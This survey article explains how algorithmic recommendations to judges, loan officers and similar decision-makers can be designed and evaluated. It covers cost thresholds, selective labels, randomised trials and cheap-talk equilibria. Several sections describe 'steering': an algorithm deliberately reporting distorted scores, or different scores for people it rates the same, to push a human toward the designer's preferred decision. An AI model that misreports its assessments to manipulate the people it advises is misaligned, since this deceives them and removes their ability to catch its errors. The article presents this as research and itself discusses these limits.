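# Algorithms that advise a judge: how recommendations should be designed when a person keeps the final decision

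## Who decides what when an algorithm advises a judge?

In algorithm-assisted decision-making, a computer program predicts or recommends something about a case and a person makes the decision. Some judges in the United States see a statistical estimate of the defendant's risk when they set bail. Loan officers look at a credit score before they approve or refuse an application, and doctors and hiring managers use similar tools. The person may follow the advice, adjust it or ignore it. Because the person has this freedom, an algorithm that predicts well can still leave the final decisions no better than before, and the advice that leads to the best decisions may differ from the decision the algorithm would make on its own.

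### From case data to decision

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a chain from data to algorithm to recommendation to human to decision. They use "judge" for any person at the end of that chain, so a loan officer is also a judge, and a member of the judiciary is called a court judge. The designer, such as a court system or bank, chooses the recommendation rule, which is how the algorithm turns data into advice. The judge has a decision rule, which maps the advice and whatever else the judge knows to a final decision.

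In sentencing, the algorithm uses features of the case and the defendant to recommend a sentence length, and the judge then passes a sentence that may differ from it. At bail hearings, the advice is more often a risk score, a number or category for the predicted chance of a bad outcome. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. It uses nine factors about criminal history and age to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local information, such as the jurisdiction's resources, to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature, and the judge decides between the two.

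The chain of decisions is shorter in lending. The algorithm turns an applicant's credit history and income into a score. The loan officer then accepts or rejects the application and, if they accept it, sets the interest rate.

If the recommendation took effect by itself, this would be full automation. If a formula averaged the officer's estimate with the algorithm's, it would be a hybrid system, in which the algorithm's estimate feeds directly into the outcome. Xu and Dean distinguish their work from research on hybrid systems. In the advisory arrangement, the recommendation affects the outcome only if it changes what the judge does, so the designer controls only the recommendation rule. Xu and Dean think this arrangement is more common in practice, partly because it preserves human agency and accountability. Imai (2025), in a talk on the Dane County trial, gave a similar reason: "we may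 want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable".

### What each party wants

The designer cares about results across many cases. For a court system, the result that matters is public safety, weighed against the cost of jailing people. For a bank, it is profit. The designer worries that a judge will ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

The judge wants to get the case right but has other concerns too. Xu and Dean give the examples of a loan manager who is lenient towards applicants of his own racial group and a hiring manager who disregards the firm's affirmative action policy. Reading also takes effort, and a judge can take in only part of a thick file, so even one who distrusts the algorithm's designer has a reason to look at the score. A judge may also fear being blamed for a visible mistake.

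Defendants and loan applicants choose neither the recommendation rule nor the decision rule, though they live with the errors. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that in lending, approving a loan that defaults hurts mainly the lender, while a needless refusal hurts mainly the applicant.

### Where to draw the line

How risky may a case be before the judge should refuse? The answer depends only on how bad the two errors are. Call the cost of a needless refusal $c_I$ (jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, turning away someone who would have repaid). Call the cost of a harmful approval $c_{II}$, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If $p$ is the chance of harm, approval has an expected cost of $p\,c_{II}$ and refusal has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_I$. Approval is the better choice as long as

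$$p\,c_{II} \le (1-p)\,c_I, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \le \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}.$$

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses this threshold as the baseline for a judge without advice. If a needless refusal costs 1 and a harmful approval costs 4, the threshold is 1/(1+4) = 0.2, or 20 percent. An applicant with a 10 percent chance of default has an expected cost of 0.4 if approved and 0.9 if refused, so the officer should approve. At 30 percent, the expected costs are 1.2 and 0.7, so the officer should refuse. At the 20 percent threshold, both are 0.8.

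The formula doesn't specify whose costs to include. A bank that counts only its own money will set $c_I$ to the interest it forgoes and leave out the applicant's loss from being refused. If including that loss raised $c_I$ from 1 to 2, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to a third, and applicants whose risk falls between those values would get a loan.

Applying the threshold also requires a calibrated risk score $p$, meaning that among people with a score of 0.2, about 20 in 100 go on to default or reoffend. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A score that gave every applicant the average default rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one applicant from another. Many tools do not display a probability. Two of the three scores in Dane County have six levels, so a judge who wants to apply a 0.2 threshold has to decide what probability a "4" represents.

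### Why the decision departs from the advice

Even if the designer applies the 0.2 threshold and the algorithm produces a calibrated score, the judge can still decide differently, and the reason matters a good deal.

The judge and the algorithm's designer may have different goals. A judge who regards a harmful release as nine times as bad as a needless detention will detain any defendant whose probability of causing harm is above 0.1. This judge would detain a defendant with a score of 0.15, whom the designer would release. Both have read the score correctly, so a more accurate algorithm would not resolve their disagreement.

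The person and the algorithm may also have different information. McLaughlin and Spiess allow each side to have private information, meaning facts about the case that the other side does not see. A court judge hears the defendant answer questions, while the algorithm draws on patterns from a large database of past defendants. Similarly, suppose a loan applicant has a score of 0.15, but the loan officer knows that the applicant's employer is about to close. The officer's estimate may then rise to 0.35. If the officer refuses the loan for that reason, the bank should welcome the override (a final decision against the recommendation).

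The person making the decision may also misread the algorithm's probabilities, since people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Xu and Dean give the example of a loan manager who sees a 0.8 chance of repayment and acts as if it were 0.67, which turns a default risk of 0.2 into 0.33. With the same distortion, a true default risk of 1/17, about 6 percent, feels like 20 percent. A manager who sincerely applies the bank's 20 percent threshold would therefore refuse every applicant whose risk is between 6 and 20 percent, all of whom the bank wants as customers. An algorithm that had learned this habit could adjust its numbers to offset it, but that would have its own problems.

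A judge may also fear being blamed for an override. McLaughlin and Spiess observe that a hiring manager can explain a poor hire more easily if every indicator was positive than if an algorithm advised against the candidate. They expect some mistakes to be penalized more than others. A court judge who releases a defendant against a high-risk assessment may face an outcry if the defendant commits a crime, but one who jails a harmless defendant faces little scrutiny, because nobody sees how that defendant would have behaved if released. This fear, which McLaughlin and Spiess build into a formal model, has the opposite effect from the other three. It keeps the judge close to the recommendation even when the judge's private information supports a different decision.

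A log of overrides doesn't show which of these causes led to each one. The officer who knew about the closing employer and the manager who misread the score would both be recorded as refusing when the algorithm recommended approval, but the designer would want more overrides like the officer's and fewer like the manager's.

### Three yardsticks

Testing whether the advice helps requires comparing the results of the judge alone, the algorithm alone, and the judge with advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses the term "automation benchmark" for the algorithm's best rule, carried out without a judge. Complementarity means that the judge with advice does better than either the judge or the algorithm alone.

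An example from their 2022 paper shows where such a gain can come from. The judge sees one number between 0 and 1, the algorithm sees another, each value is equally likely, and the two numbers are independent. Harm follows an approval exactly when the numbers add up to 1 or more. Whoever sees only one of them has to guess at the other. With error costs of 1 and 4, the judge alone and the algorithm alone each refuse above 0.2 and each incur an expected cost of 0.40 per case. Now let the algorithm send the judge a single word, "approve" if its number is at most one half and "refuse" otherwise. The judge responds by approving up to 0.6 after the first word and up to 0.1 after the second, and the expected cost falls to 0.20. One word of advice has halved the losses. (The algorithm switches words at one half here, although it would refuse from 0.2 upwards if it made the decisions itself.)

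That judge has no biases, no fear of blame and a perfect understanding of the recommendation rule, and real judges do less well. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found 53 articles reporting results for the person alone, the algorithm alone and the person assisted by the algorithm. The assisted person did best in only 16 of them. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which combinations of human and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks.

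Adherence, meaning how often the judge takes the recommended action, is easier to count than any of the three results, but it can mislead. In an earlier version of the Dane County paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that the court judge's decision matched the recommendation in 716 of 948 cases (76 percent) when the judge had seen it, and in 659 of 943 cases (70 percent) when the judge had not. Most of the apparent adherence among judges who saw the recommendation would have occurred without it, and neither figure measures whether the decisions were good.

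### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of these comparisons run into missing data, because earlier human decisions affect which outcomes are recorded. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would have stayed out of trouble only if the defendant goes free. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Consumer credit has two filters, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out, since the lender must approve the applicant and the applicant must accept the terms.

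D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student, when he consulted for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. He could use repayment records to check the algorithm when it rejected people the loan officers had approved, but not when it approved people the officers had refused, because those people had never received a loan. A company that hopes to extend credit to more people needs to know whether such applicants would repay.

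Private information makes this worse. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one threatens a witness in the courtroom. The judge jails that one and releases the other, who behaves well. An algorithm trained on released defendants will give both the same low score. That score can be well calibrated for released defendants and far too low for jailed ones, and no test on the available data will reveal the problem, because such a test measures error only among people with recorded outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes this point about benchmark evaluations in general.

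Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed one partial remedy, contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because that group provides the most observed outcomes. The algorithm hypothetically jails the riskiest of them until its release rate equals that of a stricter colleague. The researcher then compares how many released defendants have bad outcomes under the algorithm and under that colleague. The comparison works if the judges see similar mixes of cases. Contraction can only remove people from the released group, so it cannot test an algorithm that would release someone the lenient judge detained.

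Ben-Michael and colleagues use randomisation instead. The judge sees the recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases, so the share of people who would behave well if released should be the same in both groups, even though nobody can observe it. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases without advice the judge releases 700 people, of whom 610 behave well and 90 reoffend. Out of 1,000 cases with advice the judge releases 680, of whom 600 behave well and 80 reoffend. Ten fewer well-behaved people went free, so there must have been ten more needless detentions. There were also ten fewer harmful releases. If a needless detention counts as 1 and a harmful release as 4, the advice reduced the total harm by 40 - 10 = 30. This comparison does not require knowing the total number of needless detentions in either group, but it assumes that whether the judge saw a score affects a defendant's conduct only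 through the decision.

The same method does not work for the algorithm alone, because it released nobody, so the data give only a range for how it compares with the human. Suppose a loan officer refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the algorithm would have approved 50 of those 300 and otherwise agreed with the officer. If a default counts four times as much as a repayment, the algorithm beats the officer by 50 if all 50 would have repaid and loses by 200 if all 50 would have defaulted. D'Amour shows that this range widens with the share of applicants whom the officer refused but the algorithm would have approved. A randomised trial can narrow it. Among the people the algorithm would approve, the researcher can count repayments in whichever trial group reveals more of them, and do the same separately for defaults.

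## Can an algorithm that has learned a judge's habits steer the decision?

The loan manager who treats a 0.8 chance of repayment as 0.67 makes the same mistake every time, so a designer who knows about it can plan around it. Xu and Dean ask how far that idea can go. They begin with a judge whose decision rule is fixed and who has no suspicion that the advice might be slanted. (A judge who does suspect it will change the rule, which makes for a different and harder problem.)

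In their model, every quantity lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better for the applicant or defendant, the reverse of a risk score. The algorithm uses the whole case file $x$ to compute $m = f(x)$, the ideal decision from the designer's point of view, and then sends the judge a recommendation $n$. The judge combines $n$ with only part of the file, $x'$, to reach the decision $y = g(n, x')$. A truthful algorithm would send $n = m$, while a steering algorithm sends whichever $n$ brings $y$ closest to $m$, even if $n$ differs from $m$.

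### Which decisions can the advice reach?

Xu and Dean say that the algorithm has full control of the judge in a case if some recommendation makes the final decision equal the ideal one. That happens exactly when

$$f(x) \in \{\, g(n, x') : n \in [0,1] \,\}.$$

The ideal decision has to be one that this judge would make, given some recommendation, in a case that looks like this one. This condition nearly restates the definition, but it means the designer needs to find out the harshest and most lenient decisions the judge would ever make in such a case. If the judge's decision varies continuously with the recommendation, some recommendation will produce any decision between those two.

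An algorithm can fully steer a judge's decisions even if the judge considers only a narrow range of them. Xu and Dean imagine a judge who looks only at the type of crime and considers only harsh sentences for murder. If the ideal sentence for murder is always harsh, the algorithm still has full control. It doesn't if the ideal decision for some defendant is 0.8 and the judge never goes that high for anyone who looks the same to the judge as that defendant.

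This can happen even when the judge isn't stubborn. Suppose a loan officer forms a first impression of an applicant's chance of repayment, then settles halfway between that impression and the algorithm's score, $n$. If the first impression is 0.3, the decision is $y = 0.15 + 0.5n$, which ranges from 0.15 at a score of 0 to 0.65 at a score of 1, meaning certain repayment. No score can therefore bring the decision up to 0.8 for an applicant whose true chance of repayment is 0.8. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, point out that this kind of averaging is common in experiments on advice-taking.

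If the officer only has to say yes or no, missing the target may do no harm. An officer who approves everyone above 0.6 will approve this applicant on any score above 0.9. Controlling a sentence length or an interest rate exactly is harder, although yes-or-no decisions also give the designer less to learn from.

### A straight line in log-odds

To get numbers out of the model, Xu and Dean borrow a curve that the psychologists Gonzalez and Wu proposed in 1999 for the way people perceive probabilities:

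$$y = \frac{\delta n^{\gamma}}{\delta n^{\gamma} + (1-n)^{\gamma}}.$$

It is easier to read in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't (a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4):

$$\frac{y}{1-y} = \delta \left(\frac{n}{1-n}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope $\gamma$ and intercept $\log\delta$, which is why the rule is called "linear in log odds".

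The parameter $\delta$ measures leniency. It multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the score. In the model it depends on what the judge sees of the case, so the same judge can have one $\delta$ for women and another for men. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how strongly the judge responds to differences between scores. When both equal 1, the judge takes every score at face value. As $\gamma$ falls, the judge distinguishes less between scores in the middle. Xu and Dean compare the extreme case to a child who understands "certainly will" and "certainly will not" and treats everything else as "maybe".

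For any $\gamma$ above zero, the algorithm has full control of this judge. The curve starts at 0, ends at 1 and rises without a break, so exactly one recommendation leads to each target:

$$\frac{n}{1-n} = \left(\frac{1}{\delta}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The rule depends heavily on the two end points. It assumes that a judge who is told "1" will go all the way to 1, which the averaging officer would not do.

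The loan manager has $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so he takes the square root of the reported odds. This turns odds of 4 (a probability of 0.8) into odds of 2 (a probability of 0.67). For him to reach odds of 4, the algorithm must report odds of 16, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

The corrections grow quickly towards the top of the scale. For a true chance of 0.95 (odds of 19), the algorithm has to report 0.997 (odds of 361). That score implies about 3 defaults per 1,000 applicants, but the manager will see 50. A coarse display also limits the algorithm's control. If the screen shows nothing higher than 0.99, the manager's decision can't go above 0.91, and full control fails for every applicant whose true chance is higher than that.

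*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) applies the same inversion to a one-parameter curve from prospect theory, the standard psychological account of choice under risk. The approximate inverse recovers the original probability to within one percentage point on average. Inverting a curve is evidently easier than knowing whether it describes the judge.

### The same target, two different scores

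If a judge is lenient towards one group, the algorithm may have to give different recommendations for defendants who should get the same decision. Xu and Dean describe a judge who makes pretrial release decisions and pays attention only to the defendant's sex. For a woman and a man who should both get a decision of 0.4, the algorithm has to recommend 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man.

Xu and Dean draw this judge's curves without stating the parameters, but $\gamma = 0.5$ with $\delta = 1.1$ for women and $\delta = 0.5$ for men reproduces both numbers. For the man, the target odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. Dividing by $\delta$ gives 1.33, and squaring gives 1.78, which is a probability of 0.64. With the same parameters, a truthful 0.4 for both would have led to decisions of 0.47 for the woman and 0.29 for the man. Steering closes that gap, but it requires the tool to show very different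 scores for two people it rates the same.

Xu and Dean leave open why the judge treats the groups differently. The judge may be prejudiced, or may be relying on what they know about averages, since women have been more likely than men to appear in court when released. If $f$ already takes sex into account, the judge is counting it twice, and the correction is right under either explanation. If the designer had left sex out of the file, the judge's leniency might reflect information that the algorithm lacks, and the correction would remove it.

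The formula uses the same calculation to correct a judge who misreads the score and to overrule one whose considered opinion favors another outcome. Whether steering is legitimate therefore depends on facts that the calculation leaves out.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

All this assumes that the designer knows $\delta$ and $\gamma$. Xu and Dean show that the designer can learn them from a record of past cases if the record includes two cases that look alike to the judge but received different recommendations.

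Suppose the same court judge decides the cases of two male defendants. The first has a score of 0.8 (odds of 4) and gets a decision of 0.5 (odds of 1). The second has a score of 0.5 (odds of 1) and gets a decision of one third (odds of 0.5). The judge sees no difference between the two men, so $\delta$ is the same for both and cancels out when the first man's decision odds are divided by the second's. The score odds differ by a factor of 4 and the decision odds by a factor of 2, so $4^{\gamma} = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Because the second man's score odds are 1, his decision odds equal $\delta$, which is 0.5.

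The designer can usually obtain such pairs from truthful scores. The algorithm uses more of the file than the judge does, so two defendants who look identical to the judge often have different true scores. Adding random noise to the recommendations could also produce such pairs, but Xu and Dean note that this may be unacceptable because real people would bear the errors. A designer can instead run the tool honestly for a year, learn the judge's curve from the records and then start steering.

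Without such pairs the method fails. If the algorithm also used only sex, giving every woman 0.6 and every man 0.5, the record would contain one decision for women and one for men. Nobody could tell whether the women did better because of their scores or because of the judge's leniency.

When a judge uses several features, the data must also satisfy the rank condition. Xu and Dean let $\delta$ depend on a weighted sum of those features, and the designer can learn the weights only if the features vary separately in the data. If every woman in the record has a clean history and every man has a prior conviction, the designer can't distinguish leniency towards women from leniency towards first offenders, and so can't determine what the algorithm should recommend for a woman with a conviction.

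The decisions must also be on a continuous scale, because a record of approvals and refusals shows only the score at which the judge switches between them. The loan manager, applying the bank's 20 percent limit on default risk, would switch at 0.94. A manager who reads scores correctly but accepts at most a 6 percent risk would switch at the same score, so the record could not distinguish the two. But the designer needs only the switching point to steer a judge who makes yes-or-no decisions.

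### How much does noise matter?

Xu and Dean assume that a judge who faces the same facts twice decides the same way twice. They present their results as the limit of what is possible in the best case, and small departures from that case can cause substantial errors. Suppose the judge above was lenient one morning and gave the second man 0.4 instead of one third. The same calculation would put $\gamma$ at 0.29 and $\delta$ at 0.67, and the algorithm would recommend 0.50 instead of 0.64 for the man whose target is 0.4. On an ordinary day, the judge would turn that recommendation into one third instead of the intended 0.4. More cases would average out this variation if the judge's responses do scatter around a curve.

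In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), published the year before Xu and Dean's paper, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested whether an algorithm that had learned people's habits could steer their decisions. Participants answered 32 either-or questions, such as which period a painting came from, which American city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic or which income level a person in census data had. They marked their answer and their confidence in it on a slider, then saw the advice marked on the same slider and could move their own mark. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of an earlier group of people. It was right about 80 percent of the time, and its confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

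People moved the slider only about half the time, from 35 percent of answers in the sarcasm task to 56 percent in the cities task. The researchers therefore used a two-stage description of behaviour, in which a person first decides whether to heed the advice and then how far to move. One small neural network predicted the first step and another the second. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues had based the two-stage description on more than 1,100 crowdworkers in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021).

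Using these predictions, the researchers looked for the best way to restate the advice. They allowed the displayed log-odds to be a multiple $\alpha$ of the true log-odds plus a constant $\beta$, always in the direction of the favoured answer. For Xu and Dean's loan manager, the best setting would be $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0$, since doubling the log-odds is the same as squaring the odds. The fit to real people gave a large $\beta$ instead, so the displayed confidence jumps away from 50 percent as soon as the advice favours either answer. Even with a $\beta$ of 1, nobody would see a confidence below 73 percent. The researchers take this to mean that advice is useless to people until it is stated confidently enough to shift their judgement.

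They then randomly assigned new American participants, 50 per task, to receive either the original or the inflated version. Accuracy improved more with the inflated version in nearly every task. The same rule, unchanged, raised British participants' final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. Across both countries, the gain was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

That is decent evidence that steering can work on people, but the conditions favoured it. The advice was generally better than the participants' own judgments, so anything that made them copy it more would help, and the gains were largest in the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. The study didn't test experts. The fitted model also predicts that people are most likely to change their answers when the advice is confident and wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their advice can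 mislead and say the method isn't suitable for practical use.

Inflating confidence helps here because confidence affects whether people listen. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a case where it would not help. A person facing a series of decisions has a fixed probability of following the algorithm's plan throughout, and otherwise follows their own plan throughout. The average result is a weighted average of the two plans' results, so the best plan to recommend is the one that would give the best results if followed, however often people ignore it.

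A person's inattention to advice may be partly predictable. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) cites evidence that whether a person accepts advice can be predicted, largely from how confident they are in their own answer, and uses that pattern to decide how to advise them.

### A second adviser in the room

Unlike Xu and Dean's judge, the person Liu and Sinchaisri study may ask a chatbot for a second opinion after reading the official recommendation. They model a person who averages a prior guess with the advice. Without a chatbot, steering is easy. In their experiment, people who saw only the official system put a weight of 0.65 on its recommendation and 0.35 on their own first forecast. To move such a person from a first guess of 400 to a target of 500, the system should recommend about 554, since 0.35 × 400 + 0.65 × 554 ≈ 500.

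If people always consult a chatbot, the designer can largely offset its influence by asking it the same question and shifting the recommendation the other way. Steering is harder when the designer doesn't know whether they will consult it, because the designer must choose one number in advance and no single number hits the target in both cases. If the chatbot is off by 100, has the relative influence that Liu and Sinchaisri estimated and is consulted half the time, their formula implies a typical miss of about 16 even with the best possible recommendation. The designer then can't reliably hit the target, even though every decision is within the judge's range.

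Their experiment had 69 students play a city manager who forecasts things like the number of applications to a grant programme. In some rounds the official system offset the chatbot's error by recommending a number as far above the true outcome as the chatbot's was below it, or the reverse, so the average of the two was exactly right. The students' average error was 24.9 with the offsetting advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice. Averaged person by person, the reduction was 5.5, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so the offset may have had no effect. The experimenters also computed the offsetting recommendation from the true outcome, which no designer in the field would have.

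The students gave some weight to their own first forecasts and weighed the two systems unequally, and the offset didn't account for either. They also differed so much from one another that a rule fitted to the average student would describe few of them. When they had to type in a code to see the chatbot's advice, 20 of the 69 never saw it in ten rounds and three saw it every time.

One response is to drop the formula for how the person behaves. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, learn from past data which outcomes tend to follow each way of presenting the advice, and pick the presentation with the lowest predicted loss. The data must cover the presentations being considered, a broader form of Xu and Dean's requirement that recommendations vary. Gao and Pang's team found their method comparable to or better than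 the alternatives they tried, but in one of their three tests a simulator fitted to real data generated the human responses. Their system can also bypass the person or blend the person's answer with the algorithm's, which a system that only advises cannot do.

### Experts who hardly respond

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, in effect tested in the field whether an algorithm can control professionals' decisions. A selective American university showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy that gave different scores to over 70 percent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the officer saw. Xu and Dean's method calls for this variation, in which the recommendation changes while the file stays the same.

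A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even where the two models disagreed substantially. In the log-odds rule, that would be a $\gamma$ close to zero, and a designer could have done almost nothing to shift these officers' decisions by changing the score. This is partly because the officers read essays and recommendation letters, and the university offered the score as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, with no cutoff. People with little information besides the score may behave quite differently. In *(De)Noise* (2024), respondents who could revise their estimates after seeing an algorithm's prediction moved most of them towards it and very few away from it.

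### Knowledge that looks like a bad habit

The officers who read the essays also had information that the model lacked. Xu and Dean assume that the judge sees nothing the algorithm doesn't, which seems the hardest of their assumptions to defend. They also assume that the algorithm always knows the ideal decision. Under those two assumptions, every departure from the recommendation is a mistake. Without them, a designer who achieves full control over the decision also prevents the judge from catching any of the algorithm's errors.

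Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow an algorithm when the score on the screen misestimated the risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. A steering algorithm trained on their records would have treated some of those overrides as a habit to offset and pushed harder against them.

Some overrides may still need correcting. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was worth more, and too little when it was worth less. Xu and Dean suggest that the algorithm could either prompt the judge for the missing facts and then use all the information to steer the decision, or try to separate the judge's bias from the judge's knowledge and correct only the bias. They consider the second approach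 difficult in general because it requires assumptions about what the judge could know and want.

### Habits that don't stay put

A learned rule also works only while the judge keeps to it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that participants' unaided predictions improved over the rounds, although their only feedback was the algorithm's own predictions. The advising policy in that study adapted by giving significantly less advice as people improved. A fixed correction does not adapt. If the loan manager learns to read probabilities properly but the algorithm still reports 0.94 for a true 0.8, he will take the number at face value and approve people whom the bank would turn down.

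According to Lee and colleagues, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia relied less on risk scores over time. A designer could keep re-estimating the rule, but a judge who notices this may behave strategically while the algorithm is still learning. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, construct learning methods meant to withstand such manipulation.

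## What happens when the judge expects slanted advice?

A loan manager whose screen shows a 99.7 percent chance of repayment, and who then sees one such applicant in twenty default, can work out that someone inflated the number. He will start to discount the scores, which gives the designer a reason to inflate them further. The last part of Xu and Dean's paper concerns a judge like this, who knows that the advice may be slanted and responds as well as possible. (They leave open how the judge finds out.)

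Xu and Dean also change the reason for the disagreement. Their judge reads probabilities correctly but consciously wants a different outcome. Their example is a loan officer who believes women should get more loans.

### Taking turns

Xu and Dean begin with a game in which the designer and the judge take turns. They keep the log-odds rule with $\gamma = 1$, but $\delta$ now describes what the judge wants. With $\delta = 2$, the judge wants the odds of the decision to be twice the true odds. For an applicant whose true value $m$ is 0.5 (odds of 1), the designer wants a decision of 0.5, while the judge wants 0.667 (odds of 2).

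In the first round the algorithm has to be truthful, so it recommends 0.5. The judge doubles the odds and decides 0.667. The designer now expects the doubling and halves the odds in advance, which lowers the recommendation to 0.333 and the decision to 0.5. In the third round the judge knows about the halving and multiplies the recommended odds by 4, doubling them once to recover the truth and again to reach the preferred decision of 0.667. The designer then divides the true odds by 4, and so on.

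| Round | Who has just adjusted | Recommendation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 2 | Designer | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Judge | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 4 | Designer | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Judge | 0.2 | 0.667 |
| 6 | Designer | 0.111 | 0.5 |

In this game, each side considers only the current round, and whoever moved last gets the decision they want. The decision swings between the same two values while the recommendation sinks towards 0. If a new loan officer arrived in round six and took the recommendation of 0.111 at face value, they would double its odds and decide 0.2, far below what either side wants for that applicant.

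After $k$ moves by the designer, the recommended odds are the true odds divided by $2^k$. A judge who knows $k$ can multiply by $2^k$ to recover the true odds, so in theory no information is lost in any finite number of rounds. But the recommendations crowd together near 0. After ten moves, an applicant with a true value of 0.5 gets a recommendation of 0.001, and one with 0.8 gets 0.004. A screen with two decimals would show 0.00 for both, and for everyone else below about 0.84. In the limit, the algorithm recommends 0 for every case except a perfect 1, and the judge decides 0 after a recommendation of 0 and 1 after anything higher. By then the designer has lost control of the judge's decisions, and the recommendations no longer distinguish between cases with true values below 1.

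### Advice that only names a range

Xu and Dean then let the designer and the judge choose their rules at the same time, so that each rule is the best response to the other. This is a game of cheap talk, in which the designer can send any advice without penalty and isn't bound by a rule fixed in advance, and the judge can't verify the advice. Xu and Dean take the solution from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the classic model of a well-informed sender who advises someone with different preferences.

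Fully honest recommendations can't last when the designer and the judge want different decisions. Suppose the judge always wants a decision 0.05 higher than the designer does. If the judge believed every recommendation, an applicant with a true value of 0.5 would get 0.55. The designer would then report 0.45 to bring the decision down to 0.5, and the judge would have no reason to keep believing the reports. Crawford and Sobel showed that the result is a partition equilibrium, in which the designer divides the scale into ranges and reveals only which range the case falls in.

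Mark Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the ranges for a simple case. (He is not the Dean who wrote with Xu.) The true value $m$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The designer's loss from a decision $y$ is $(y-m)^2$ and the judge's loss is $(y-m-b)^2$, so the judge always wants $b$ more than the designer. A judge who knows only that $m$ lies between the cuts $m_{i-1}$ and $m_i$ does best by taking the midpoint and adding $b$:

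$$y_i = \frac{m_{i-1}+m_i}{2} + b.$$

An applicant who sits exactly on the cut $m_i$ could go into the range below or the range above. The designer has to be indifferent between the two, because otherwise the designer would move such applicants across and the cut would shift. The lower decision must therefore be as far below $m_i$ as the higher one is above it:

$$m_i - y_i = y_{i+1} - m_i, \quad\text{which gives}\quad m_{i+1}-m_i = (m_i - m_{i-1}) - 4b.$$

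Each range is $4b$ shorter than the one below it. With $N$ ranges that together cover the scale, the top one has length $1/N - 2b(N-1)$. That length is positive only if

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1.$$

For $b = 0.05$, three ranges are possible (the left side is 0.6) and four are not (it would be 1.2). The three ranges have lengths 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, with cuts at 0.533 and 0.867. The judge's decisions are 0.317, 0.75 and 0.983. An applicant with a true value of 0.1 and one with 0.5 get the same decision, 0.317, although both parties would like to treat them very differently.

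The low ranges are wide because the designer always wants to push the judge lower. A designer who slants advice would send a low report anyway, so a low report can't convey much detail. A high report is easier to believe because it goes against the designer's interest.

As $b$ grows, the number of possible ranges falls, from seven at $b = 0.01$ to three at 0.05 and two at 0.1. From $b = 0.25$ onwards there is only one range, so the advice carries no information. Xu and Dean should have written that the number is "nonincreasing" in the disagreement, not "nondecreasing". Their next sentence correctly links more informative advice to closer agreement.

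The two sides may not reach the most informative outcome. At $b = 0.05$ there are also equilibria with one or two ranges. In the one-range equilibrium, usually called babbling, the designer sends the same advice whatever the truth and the judge ignores it. Babbling is always possible, because a judge who expects uninformative advice has no reason to listen, and a designer who expects to be ignored has no reason to be informative. The meaning of the words is also a convention. Mark Dean remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams, provided that both sides know what they stand for.

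Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected errors in the original proof that partition equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds. However, it requires the judge and the designer to disagree at 0 and 1, where the log-odds judge agrees with the designer. Xu and Dean therefore apply the theorem only to cases away from both ends, which strictly describes a game in which clear-cut cases never arise.

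In the model, one reason a judge might ignore a good algorithm is that the judge believes its designer's goals differ too much from the judge's own. The admissions officers who hardly responded to their scores behaved as the theory predicts for a large $b$, although they also had other reasons to give the scores little weight.

### What a binding promise is worth

The designer pays for this vagueness too. For any recommendation rule that the judge understands, the designer's average loss is

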